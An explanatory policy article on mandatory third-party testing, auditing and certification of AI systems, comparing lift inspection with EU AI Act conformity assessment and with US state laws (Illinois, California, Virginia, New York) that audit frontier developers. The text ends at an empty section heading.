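# Mandatory third-party testing of high-risk AI systems, and whether it can keep pace with changing models

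## What third-party testing of AI is and why updates make it difficult

In third-party testing of AI, a body independent of both the developer and the buyer examines an AI system or the company that develops it. Governments have long required outside checks for lifts, cars and company accounts, and some now require them for AI. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires them for certain products and uses. Recent US state laws apply instead to the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, the large systems behind chatbots and AI agents. In either case, the tester examines the system or company at one point in time, but developers keep changing their systems afterwards, sometimes every few weeks.

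### Who checks, and what they check

People who write about AI often use "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system to expose its weaknesses) interchangeably, as Bogen (2025) found in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the US non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology. Product testing has more precise terms. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, classifies assessments by who performs them. In a first-party assessment, the maker checks its own product. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the product, like a buyer who tries out software before paying for it. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

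Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant whom the maker hires and directs is still doing first-party work, because the maker controls the testing. Some of what AI companies call outside testing may therefore be first-party too. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, lists adding capacity as one use of outside assessors, for when a developer lacks expertise or is in the middle of intensive testing. That can be valuable, but it is self-assessment if the developer decides what the assessors look at and what happens to their findings. Bogen treats independence as a matter of degree that depends on who picks the systems, who sets the questions and who decides what to disclose.

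Third parties can test, audit or certify. *Testing* means determining a characteristic of something by a set procedure. For example, a tester might feed ten thousand job applications to a hiring tool and compare how often it recommends men and women. In an *audit*, the auditor gathers information and judges how far something meets requirements set beforehand. An audit can cover a whole organisation, in which case the auditor reads records, interviews staff and checks whether the company followed its own safety policy. *Certification* is a third party's formal statement that something meets the requirements, and it may rest on tests, audits or both. When the maker issues the same statement, it is called a "declaration".

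Tests and audits miss different things. An audit may find excellent procedures at a company whose product is biased. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for auditing whole companies because a test of a released model does not cover the models a company uses only in-house or the security of its computers. Several of them work for organisations that are paid to assess AI. In notes on the forum LessWrong, Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood, makes a related distinction between producing new facts about a system and weighing existing evidence. The two tasks require different skills, and Buck doubts that one organisation needs to do both.

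Testing bodies also have to be checked. *Accreditation* is formal recognition that a testing body is competent and impartial, which is different from approval of the things it tests. HSE's *Thorough examination and testing of lifts* (2019), a leaflet from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, treats accreditation as a sign that an inspection firm is competent. It proves nothing about any particular lift. EU states designate testing organisations, known as notified bodies, and each designation covers only one field. The European Commission warns on its page about lifts that a body notified for machinery should not certify protective masks.

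### How the chain works for a lift

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product meets its legal requirements. It usually runs from a legal requirement to a technical standard, a test, a certificate, and then surveillance of the product in use.

The European Union's *Directive 2014/33/EU* (2014) requires every lift to have a device that prevents the car from falling freely. The device must be independent of the ropes and able to stop the car at its rated load and the highest speed the installer anticipates. The directive leaves most of the engineering to harmonised standards, which are European technical standards whose references the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. A maker that follows one gets a presumption that its product meets the corresponding legal requirements. It may choose another solution, but it then has to document in more detail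 how the product complies, according to the European Union's guide for businesses, *Conformity assessment*.

Under one route the directive allows, a notified body examines the design and a specimen lift, and later a notified body inspects each finished lift. The inspectors run the car empty and fully loaded and check that the safety devices work when the power fails. They also apply a static load of 1.25 times the rated load, then look for distortion. If the lift passes, the body issues a certificate that mentions the tests, and the body's identification number goes next to the CE marking in the car.

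Checks continue after certification. An installer who modifies an approved design in a way that may affect its conformity must tell the notified body, which decides whether the certificate is still valid or more tests are needed. Once the lift is in use, national rules govern its surveillance. In Britain, according to HSE's *Thorough examinations and inspections of lifting equipment*, a competent person should examine people-lifting equipment every six months, unless a special examination scheme sets another interval, and again after any major change. The examiner should not be the person who routinely maintains the equipment.

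All of this assumes that a lift stays much the same. Its rated load is on a plate in the car, it wears gradually, and nobody can replace its ropes remotely overnight.

### Two ways of choosing what to test

Legislators can decide which AI needs checking based on how it is used. The EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if they are used in certain areas where mistakes or bias can do someone serious harm, such as hiring, biometrics, education, credit and law enforcement. The high-risk category also includes AI in certain products that other laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The same underlying model is not high-risk when used to write birthday cards. High-risk systems don't always need an outside tester, since EU product law lets makers assess some products themselves and requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, for others. The Act's requirements for the listed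 uses are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a July 2026 amendment that postponed them, and *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

The alternative is to define high risk by developer or by capability, on the theory that a sufficiently capable general-purpose model poses risks however it is used. US state laws identify "frontier developers" by the computing power behind their models, by revenue or by both. Brundage and colleagues prefer to measure capability itself, because it is more closely related to risk than spending or computing power is. They count a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, so a model that doesn't change can leave the category as others improve. Laws can also combine the approaches. The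 EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

Many products involve both. For example, a firm may sell hiring software that runs on another company's model. Rules about use then apply to the firm, while rules about developers apply to the other company, which may never have considered its model's use in hiring. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of the firm is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model. They also accept that an audit of the model doesn't settle how it behaves in a particular high-risk setting.

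### Why outsiders, and at what price

Developers know their AI systems better than outside testers can, but they have a conflict of interest when they test them. A company racing competitors to release a product also decides whether that product is safe to release. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow what they examine or to sign off early. Even without pressure, a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that outsiders bring a wider range of expertise.

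There is some evidence that third-party testers find safety problems. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have found some when testing models before release, and the developers then fixed them. We cannot tell from these cases how many problems the institutes missed, or whether the developers' own staff would have found the same ones a little later.

Third-party testers can also have conflicts of interest. The usual example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while selling it consulting services. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a forum post on New York's AI law, cites the case and argues for strict rules on the independence of AI auditors.

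Outside testing takes time because the tester has to learn a system that the developer already knows. Deeper audits take longer and cost more because the auditors accept fewer of the company's statements on trust and check more for themselves. Mills reports a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems, but this is the cost of complying with the rules, not a tester's fee. Where testing is voluntary, only careful developers bear such costs, which is one argument for making it compulsory.

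The effect of confidentiality is harder to measure. A thorough auditor may want to inspect the inside of a model, the records of its training and the minutes of safety decisions. Developers have trade secrets to protect, and some details, such as how to get round a safeguard, would help criminals if they became public. So everyone except the auditor often sees only the conclusion, without the evidence behind it. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult. Lift testing is similar, because a notified body may release its report on a lift design only if the installer agrees, apart from its duties to the authorities.

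### A hiring tool after its test

Suppose a law requires an outside test for hiring tools, and a small software firm sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks them. The firm rents access to a large developer's language model to do the reading, and adds its own instructions, filters and settings.

On 1 March a tester certifies the tool after trying it on several thousand applications for office jobs, all in English, and finding no unlawful difference between men and women. Strictly speaking, the tester has passed a *configuration*, which is one version of the model together with the exact instructions, filters and settings in place that day.

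On 12 April the developer replaces the model with a newer version. The firm has changed nothing and may not know about the replacement. On 3 May, after complaints from customers, the firm rewrites its instructions so that the tool gives more weight to unbroken employment, which could count against women who have taken time off to raise children. On 20 June a logistics company buys the tool and starts using it to screen warehouse applicants, many of whom write in Polish or Romanian.

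By midsummer, the warehouse applicants face a tool that the tester never saw. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The new model may well be fairer than the old one, but the March result cannot show whether it is. The tester may not have heard about any of the changes, and the others each know only part of what happened. The developer knows about the model, the firm (the *provider*, in EU terms) knows about the instructions, and the logistics company (the *deployer*) knows about the applicants.

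Brundage and colleagues write that an accurate audit finding may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks", and they expect this to be normal. They want every finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Bogen makes the more basic request that assessors say which version of a system they examined.

### Three clocks

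Keeping a testing regime current means keeping up in three respects: retests, test methods and standards. Each has its own pace.

The retest clock measures the time between a change to a system and a test result for the changed system. Six months between examinations suits a lift because steel wears slowly. For the hiring tool, a retest every six months would have missed the new model, the new instructions and the new applicants. Faster retesting may be possible, since much of a software test can run again automatically once somebody has written it.

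The methods clock measures how long testers need to devise a sound test for something AI systems have just begun to do. If the hiring firm added spoken interviews, rerunning the written applications every night would not test how the system handles those interviews. Good new tests take a long time to develop, and the Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure. Meanwhile, developers keep turning models into new kinds of products, notably agents that carry out tasks with less and less supervision.

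The standards clock measures how long standards bodies and governments take to agree on what is good enough and write it down. For example, the main European safety standard for passenger lifts, EN 81-20, dates from 2014. A 2020 revision made no substantive technical changes, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/76* (2021). The European standards organisations were already planning to replace it with an international text, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Standards lifting the single market up* (2021). The replacement came out in June 2026, and standards bodies have until June 2029 to withdraw national standards that conflict with it, according to BSI's *Lifts for the transport of persons and goods* (2026). The technical rules of 2014 therefore stood for about twelve years. That need not cause much harm for lifts, because the physics of a falling lift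 car hasn't changed, but the kind of language model inside the hiring tool did not exist in 2014.

Speeding up one part of the testing process does not speed up the others. A tester can rerun an existing test within hours, but new tests take time to devise. Even with a good new test, someone must still decide what score counts as a pass. In the EU, following a new method brings no presumption of compliance until a standard containing it has appeared in the Official Journal.

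## How the European Union certifies high-risk AI systems

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of an AI system determines whether the system is high-risk. If it is, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. Providers make this assessment themselves for most uses, but outside bodies assess some biometric systems and the AI in certain physical products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the rules, took machinery out of the main regime and gave the European Commission a role in some assessments, but left most assessments to providers.

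### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. According to *Article 6*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, this applies when the system is a safety component of a product covered by a law in Annex I, or is itself such a product. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment for the product. Annex I covers lifts, toys and medical devices, among other things.

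The amendment narrowed the definition of "safety component", so that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control doesn't count. In a lift, software that keeps the doors from closing on a passenger would meet the definition, while software that sends cars to the busiest floors probably would not. However, the amended Article 6 still counts any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so the provider of the dispatching software also has to consider the consequences of its failure.

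The amendment moved machinery, including industrial robots, from Section A of Annex I, where products must meet the AI Act's requirements directly, to Section B, where most of the Act does not apply directly. It also requires the Commission to write matching AI requirements into the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028. Eleven product laws remain in Section A. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that several business organisations had asked for the same treatment in every sector that already has product-safety law.

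A system can also be high-risk because of what people use it for. Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

A provider in one of these areas can still conclude that its system is not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm and does at least one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, looks for patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing the human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people, by automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as performance at work, never qualifies for the exemption. The law firm Freshfields describes the exemption as a filter through which providers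 "self-declare". They must write down their reasoning, which national authorities can ask to see, and enter the system in an EU database.

The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines, with examples, on classifying AI systems as high-risk. The Commission published a draft on 19 May, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the final version was due by the end of the year. The final guidelines will not be binding. The Commission states in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

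### What a system has to satisfy, and from when

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set the requirements, which are the same whether the provider or an outside body checks the system. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life (Article 9) and use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on (Article 10). The provider must also write technical documentation that lets an outsider judge compliance (Article 11), make the system keep automatic logs (Article 12) and give deployers instructions that explain the system's limits (Article 13). People must be able to oversee the system and to override or stop it (Article 14). The system must be accurate, robust and secure against attack (Article 15).

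None of these articles sets a pass mark. Article 15 requires accuracy appropriate to the system, and Article 9 requires the provider to test against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. While a lift inspector can look up the load to apply, an AI assessor has to judge both whether the provider chose a sensible threshold and whether the system met it, at least until standards supply more detail.

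The amendment eased some of these requirements. Smaller companies can submit simplified technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept. For AI in products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's requirements can be limited because a product law already gives equal or better protection.

The classification rules, the requirements and the providers' duties apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, sixteen months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products, a year late. The EU postponed them mainly because standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities and testing bodies. The Commission had proposed tying the start to the availability of standards, with these same dates as the latest possible. Under the final law, the rules start on these dates whether or not the standards are ready. Most systems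 already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly.

### The routes through Article 43

Article 43 determines who makes the assessment. The table gives the position after the amendment.

| Type of system | Procedure | Does an outside body take part? | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III: the seven areas other than biometrics | Internal control (Annex VI) | No | 2 December 2027 |
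| Annex III: biometrics | Internal control (Annex VI) or a notified body (Annex VII) | Yes, unless the provider has fully applied the relevant standards or specifications and chooses internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I, Section A: lifts, toys, medical devices and others | The product law's own procedure, with the AI requirements added | Usually, though some product laws offer a route without one | 2 August 2028 |
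| Machinery | The EU's machinery law | As that law provides | AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |

Among stand-alone systems, only biometric ones ever go to a notified body. The amendment's list of codes for designating notified bodies has eleven codes for AI in products and three for stand-alone uses, all biometric: remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition.

According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a provider of biometric systems can either assess its own system or use a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself. It must use a notified body if neither exists, if it has applied a standard only in part or not at all, or if it has not applied common specifications that do exist. If the EU has published a standard with a restriction, a notified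 body is required only for the restricted part.

The compulsory outside check therefore substitutes for missing standards. If no standards exist on 2 December 2027, every new biometric system in Annex III will need assessment by a notified body. Once standards exist, a provider that follows them in full can assess its own face-recognition system. Some of the EU's product laws work the same way, though this may seem odd for a technology that the legislators evidently found more worrying than the rest of Annex III.

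For products in Section A, the AI requirements become part of the product's existing assessment. The notified body that examines a lift would also examine its AI safety component. Since the amendment, the assessment also covers the provider's quality management system (its written procedures for design, testing, data and changes), with periodic audits afterwards. Some product laws let a maker skip outside assessment if it has followed harmonised standards. A maker with high-risk AI in its product can do this only if it has also applied AI standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements.

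### A hiring tool that its provider assesses

The small firm in the earlier example sells a tool for ranking job applicants, which would fall under the employment area of Annex III. The exemption wouldn't apply, because ranking applicants by their likely performance is profiling. A tool that only copied details from CVs into a table might be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task.

The firm must follow Annex VI, the procedure for internal control. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, and it reviews its technical documentation to judge whether the tool satisfies Articles 9 to 15. It also checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after release match the documentation. A conscientious firm would test the rankings for differences between men and women, and between native and non-native speakers, and record the results, but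 how much it tests is largely its own decision.

The developer of the language model that does the reading holds much of the information the firm needs. The Act requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the firm will get, and the amendment allows fines for companies that fail to do so. A small customer may still struggle to get much information or help from a large developer, and no outside assessor will point out gaps in what it received.

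Compliance Kit's *Conformity Assessment (Article 43 EU AI Act)* lists the remaining steps for this kind of tool, which are mostly paperwork. The firm signs an EU declaration of conformity, enters the tool in the EU database and adds the CE marking to indicate that the tool complies. Software can carry the marking digitally. The tool has no certificate, so there is no expiry date. A lift inspected by a notified body carries the same marking, but with that body's number after it. Few job applicants would notice that the tool's marking lacks a number, even if they saw the marking.

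### A face-recognition system that goes to a notified body

Another company might sell cameras and software that compare the faces of people entering a stadium with photographs of banned supporters, in a country where the law allows it. This is remote biometric identification, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up edition of the Act, defines as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. Annex III excludes biometric verification, a one-to-one comparison such as a phone checking whether its owner is holding it.

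If no harmonised standards or common specifications exist yet, the company must follow Annex VII. It may choose any notified body designated for such systems, but it must declare in writing that it has not submitted the same application to another. If the buyer were a police force or an immigration authority, a public market surveillance authority would act as the notified body.

The European Commission's *Annex VII* divides the assessment into two parts. In one, the notified body checks whether the company's quality management system has sound procedures and whether the company maintains them. In the other, it examines the technical documentation of the particular AI system. Where relevant, the company must give the notified body full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate.

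The notified body starts from the company's own test results. If these come mostly from well-lit photographs of faces looking at the camera, the notified body can demand further tests on crowds in the rain under floodlights, with error rates broken down by skin colour, sex and age. If the company's tests still do not satisfy the notified body, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can ask to see the model and its parameters (the numbers set during training) only after every other reasonable means of checking has proved insufficient.

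A notified body that is satisfied with the provider's tests can therefore issue a certificate without running the system. Annex VII is closer to an audit of evidence than to a lift inspection, in which the inspector tests the car with weights. This isn't necessarily a weakness, since a good reader of test reports may notice more than a poor tester would, but the certificate depends heavily on how sceptical the assessor is. According to VDE, a German technical association, the forthcoming standard prEN 18285 should make assessments more consistent by specifying their stages and the kinds of evidence they need.

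The assessor would also look at how stadium staff use the matches. For remote identification, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A system that showed a steward only a red light, with no photograph to compare, would probably fail.

If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system and states the conclusions and any conditions. If it fails, the body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data caused the failure, the company has to retrain the system before it applies again. A certificate can last up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for AI in an Annex I product, according to the European Commission's *Article 44*, and the body can renew it after a reassessment. The body can also restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system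 stops meeting the requirements.

A certificate can last four years, but it is not meant to cover every later version of the system. The company must tell the notified body about any intended change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether to reassess the system or add a supplement to the certificate. The body must also audit the company periodically and may retest the system during these audits. Annex VII does not specify how often the audits must take place.

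The notified body's number goes next to the CE marking. The company also registers the system in the EU database, including the certificate's number and expiry date, according to Standard Intelligence's compliance guide. By the time the certificate expires, standards may well exist, and if the company has applied them in full, it could choose to assess the system itself.

### The Commission's role before release

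The amendment also made the Commission responsible for some assessments. Article 75, the operative text, gives it a much smaller role than Recital 35, part of the law's explanatory preamble, might suggest. The recital could be read to mean that Commission officials will test AI systems themselves before the systems go on sale.

Under Article 75, the Commission's AI Office supervises two groups of systems. The first is systems made by the same company or corporate group as the general-purpose model they run on. This group excludes AI in Annex I products and in critical infrastructure, systems for the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The second is AI systems that are, or are built into, very large online platforms and search engines, which the EU has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users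 there.

The AI Office is responsible for assessing these systems before release only if they are high-risk and Article 43 requires third-party assessment. Among stand-alone systems, only biometric systems can meet both conditions. If the developer of a large language model sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise the tool, but the developer would assess it alone. If the same developer sold a service that read customers' emotions from their voices, and no standards existed, the AI Office would be responsible for the assessment.

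Even then, Article 75 says that the Commission "shall entrust" the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. The provider applies to the Commission and pays the notified body directly. The practical difference may be who picks the assessor. Ordinary biometric providers choose their own notified body, which gives a body that wants their business some reason to avoid seeming difficult. Under Article 75 the Commission appears to make the choice, and it can immediately withdraw the work from a body that does it badly. According to Brinsa's commentary *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (2026), pre-market assessment was on the agenda when the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, met in September 2026.

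### Should most providers assess themselves?

The preamble to the 2024 Act justifies relying on self-assessment on the grounds that professional certifiers have their experience in product safety, and that stand-alone AI poses different kinds of risk. It therefore limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". A body that knows how to test a pressure vessel may not know how to tell whether a credit-scoring system treats immigrants fairly. A certificate from an incompetent assessor could be worse than none, because people would rely on it.

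Self-assessment is also cheaper and quicker. The Commission first estimated that compliance would cost each company at most €10,000, but it has since accepted that several of the costs could be higher, as Niestadt reports. Speed matters more for systems that change often. A provider can repeat its own assessment on the day it changes a model, while a notified body first needs an application, a file and an available assessor. Authorities can still demand a provider's documentation and, if it has cut corners, fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

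Those penalties work only if somebody notices a problem. People in a lift know when it fails, but a rejected job applicant sees only their own rejection and can't compare it with thousands of others to find out whether the tool marks down people with foreign names. The harms of hiring, credit and benefits systems are therefore hard to detect from outside after release, which is a reason to have somebody independent assess these systems beforehand. Currently, a face-recognition system at a stadium may get an outside assessment, while a system that helps decide who receives benefits never does.

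Self-assessment is harder to defend when the provider also decides whether the rules apply to it. The Commission's original proposal for the amendment would have stopped requiring providers to register systems they had exempted from the high-risk category. Telecoms companies supported the idea. Civil-society groups and the EU's data-protection authorities opposed it, and the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, argued that such a decision should not remain purely internal. The final law kept registration but shortened the form. That seems the right outcome, because registration is a small burden and an authority cannot question an exemption it doesn't know about. But the database entry only records the provider's decision, which nobody is required to check.

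The argument about capacity is stronger, though it justifies a delay more than a permanent exemption. Article 43 of the Act lets the Commission extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas of Annex III without a new law, provided it considers how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Internal control has no track record yet, and with the rules starting in December 2027, a useful one is unlikely before 2029.

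## Laws that audit the developers of the most capable models

When a law calls for auditing the developer itself, regardless of how customers use its models, the auditor may never run a model. So far only Illinois has made such audits mandatory, and its requirement does not start until 2028.

California and New York legislated first. Their laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, which describes how the company assesses and reduces the risk that its models will contribute to a catastrophe. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's commentary, groups the two with parts of the EU's AI Act as laws that generally require developers to assess and disclose how they manage risk. Neither state requires an independent party to confirm that the disclosures are true. The Illinois audit has no counterpart in either state's law, according to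 Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Apart from the audit requirement, it closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the two earlier laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

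The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Later fine-tuning counts towards the computing total, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training. From January 2027 these companies must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. The agency will publish a list of those that file, which should settle disputes about who is covered.

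The Act covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The Act therefore does not cover bias in hiring. If the small firm in the earlier example rents its language model from a company covered by the Illinois law, the auditor will visit that company but will have no reason to ask about job applicants.

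From 1 January 2028 each large developer must write, publish and follow a framework covering ten topics. In it, the developer must explain, for example, how it sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it handles the risks of models that only its own staff use. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

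The audit duty starts on the same day, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, if that is later. Every year the developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the section of the Act that contains these duties. The same section requires the developer to produce a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model and to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

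The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied". If there were material deviations, the report describes them, gives the reasons for them, and recommends improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior people are in charge of compliance and have enough authority. This goes somewhat beyond checking whether the company kept the promises in its framework, since an auditor could find that it kept all of them but left its safety staff powerless. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, which gives readers some idea of how thorough the audit was.

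The developer then has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a copy of the report, redacted to protect trade secrets, security and public safety. It sends the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. If those officials ask for access to the report, the Act still lets the developer redact it.

A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a forbidden statement faces a civil penalty. The maximum is $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company that the audit covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so its managers may well worry more about a bad report on the company's website than about the fine.

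The Act does not require the developer to adopt the auditor's recommendations or to wait for an audit before releasing a model. It also sets no date for the first report. Because the framework and audit duties begin together, the first auditors will have little history under Illinois law to examine, although California has required published frameworks since January 2026.

### Rules for auditors in California and a study in Virginia

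California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors but do not require any developer to have an audit. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) nonetheless refers to California's "new audit requirements".

California's SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", private auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The agency must also decide how to suspend or remove them. It will consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Designated organisations report each year to the agency and the legislature on their standards, their methods and any relevant changes in their funding. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no one needs to hire such an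 organisation to develop or deploy AI in California.

A developer might still hire an auditor, because in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813 will count as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. This is much weaker than immunity from liability, but a company's lawyers may value it.

According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier, more ambitious draft would have set up a state commission to publish minimum standards for complying with the law and advanced standards for systems that went substantially further. The enacted law has neither the commission nor the two levels of standards.

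The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also requires the auditor's report to include the scope, the results and the evidence for them, possible remedies for each deficiency, and whether the company followed its own safety protocols, so far as they fall within the audit's scope. The auditor must disclose anything within scope that it did not assess and any material gaps in its access, which is useful because a clean report means much less if the company withheld records.

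The auditor gives its report to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require the company to publish it. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general. The registry lists each auditor's qualifications and describes its methods, but registration is not an endorsement by the state.

The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), known as HB 797, directed a legislative commission to evaluate whether a framework for independent verification organisations would be feasible. The commission was to address licensing only if it recommended such a framework. Its report was due on 1 November 2026, and the state set aside $25,000, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The act places no duties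 on developers or auditors and has no penalties.

In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an overview from October 2026, the advocacy group Transparency Coalition expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended. The group reads the act as an instruction to recommend licensing, but the text left the commission free to conclude that Virginia should do nothing.

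### New York's testing centre

On 10 November 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a state university. More than 80 researchers will evaluate advanced AI systems and safety frameworks there, using the state's shared computing facility, Empire AI, according to Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State*. Their questions include whether people can manipulate a system, whether it can produce dangerous results and whether it compromises privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the governor's office also wants the centre to train AI safety experts.

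The state university system, SUNY, first announced the project in January 2026, before the November announcement, with a $30 million gift and $25 million from the state.

Researchers at the centre would run the models and see how they behave, which the Illinois auditor need not do. But New York's law on frontier developers, the RAISE Act, does not require outside audits, and a research centre cannot compel a company to hand over an unreleased model. The centre will presumably study models that anyone can buy or download, along with whatever developers agree to share. That could still produce good research. New York may later give the publicly funded centre more power, but for now developers face no penalty for ignoring it.

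### Outside evaluation under the EU's Code of Practice

The EU makes the clearest call for outsiders to test frontier models. Its AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The developer must evaluate the model and try to provoke harmful behaviour, but the Act does not require outsiders to do this testing.

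The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act, or refuse and demonstrate compliance in another way. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, wrote that outside testing before release was probably the most contentious measure during the drafting. Writing before the Code was final, they argued that whoever tests a general-purpose model has great discretion over the method, so a developer that tests its own model has many ways to tilt the results. They added that a start-up building on a large company's model, unlike a car maker that can demand certificates from its suppliers, gets independent information about the model only if somebody else insists on it.

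Soder and Oueslati wanted outside assessment to be the default, with an exemption only for a developer that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. The final Code came fairly close. In addition to running their own tests, signatories must have qualified, independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions.

One exception applies when a developer cannot find suitable evaluators despite looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. The exception is sensible while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it gives a reluctant developer little reason to offer evaluators attractive terms.

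The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick tests of the relevant abilities. A developer can therefore release a minor update without another outside evaluation. The developer decides whether a model qualifies, although the Commission's AI Office can question that decision.

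Evaluators' reports go to the AI Office with the developer's own report on the model. Signatories publish summaries only when this helps assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code sets no fines, but a developer that breaches the underlying duties in the AI Act faces the same maximum fine as a large provider of high-risk systems.

### Following a framework and having a safe model

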